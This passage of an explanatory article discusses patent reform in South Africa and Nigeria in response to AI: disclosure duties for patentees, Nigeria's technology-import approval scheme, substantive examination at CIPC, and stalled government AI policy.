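Okorie also wants patentees to disclose more. Applicants describe an invention when they file, usually before it goes on sale, and what they later learn from customers, tests and regulators stays private. Okorie adopts a proposal by the American scholar Jeanne Fromer that patentees tell the patent office which products they or their licensees sell under the patent. The public would then see what a patent covers in practice, and governments would know more about how companies use AI, including uses that could cause harm.

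Nigeria has a similar scheme for imported technology, which requires its companies to seek approval from a national office when they acquire technology from abroad. Okorie notes two weaknesses in it. The scheme does not cover technology leaving the country, and a 2018 appeal judgment held that an unregistered contract remains valid, although the company can't pay for the technology through a Nigerian bank. Disclosure duties of this kind would work whether the inventor was a person or a machine. They would cost patentees money, and Okorie suggests incentives to offset that.

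### Why examination matters

Every option depends on what the patent office checks. CIPC checks only formalities, so competitors have to go to court to remove a bad patent. Even one case is expensive for a small manufacturer. If AI allows companies to draft and file thousands of plausible claims cheaply, the firms least able to afford it will have to pay to remove the bad patents.

Substantive examination would stop some of these claims at the start. What counts as obvious to a specialist changes as specialists begin to use AI. A result that any competent chemist could get from a standard model should fail the inventive-step test, whoever is named as inventor. Applying the test this way would achieve much of what Mupangavanhu wants from stricter criteria, without a separate category for AI-generated inventions.

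Examining patent applications would not reveal who made an invention, because an examiner compares a claim with earlier knowledge, and a molecule looks the same whether a person or a model proposed it. To enforce a rule about inventorship, the patent office would also need a declaration about the use of AI and a penalty for lying in it.

Okorie supports a move to substantive examination and notes that many African countries have no mechanism for it. Patent offices could use AI to search earlier publications, as the American office does. In 2018 South Africa's government adopted the plan to introduce substantive examination, but in 2025 Mupangavanhu still described the country as having a depository system without it. CIPC has made more progress in storing and publishing patents electronically, which at least lets competitors find the claims they may need to contest.

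Government policy on AI has also moved slowly. The president appointed a commission on the fourth industrial revolution in 2019. In its report the next year, the commission recommended creating a path from new ideas to commercial products and changing the rules that stood in the way. Mupangavanhu argued in 2025 that South Africa needed to adopt a policy on AI. The government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Parliament can amend the Patents Act without such a policy, and the withdrawal left the 2018 plan for substantive examination in place.
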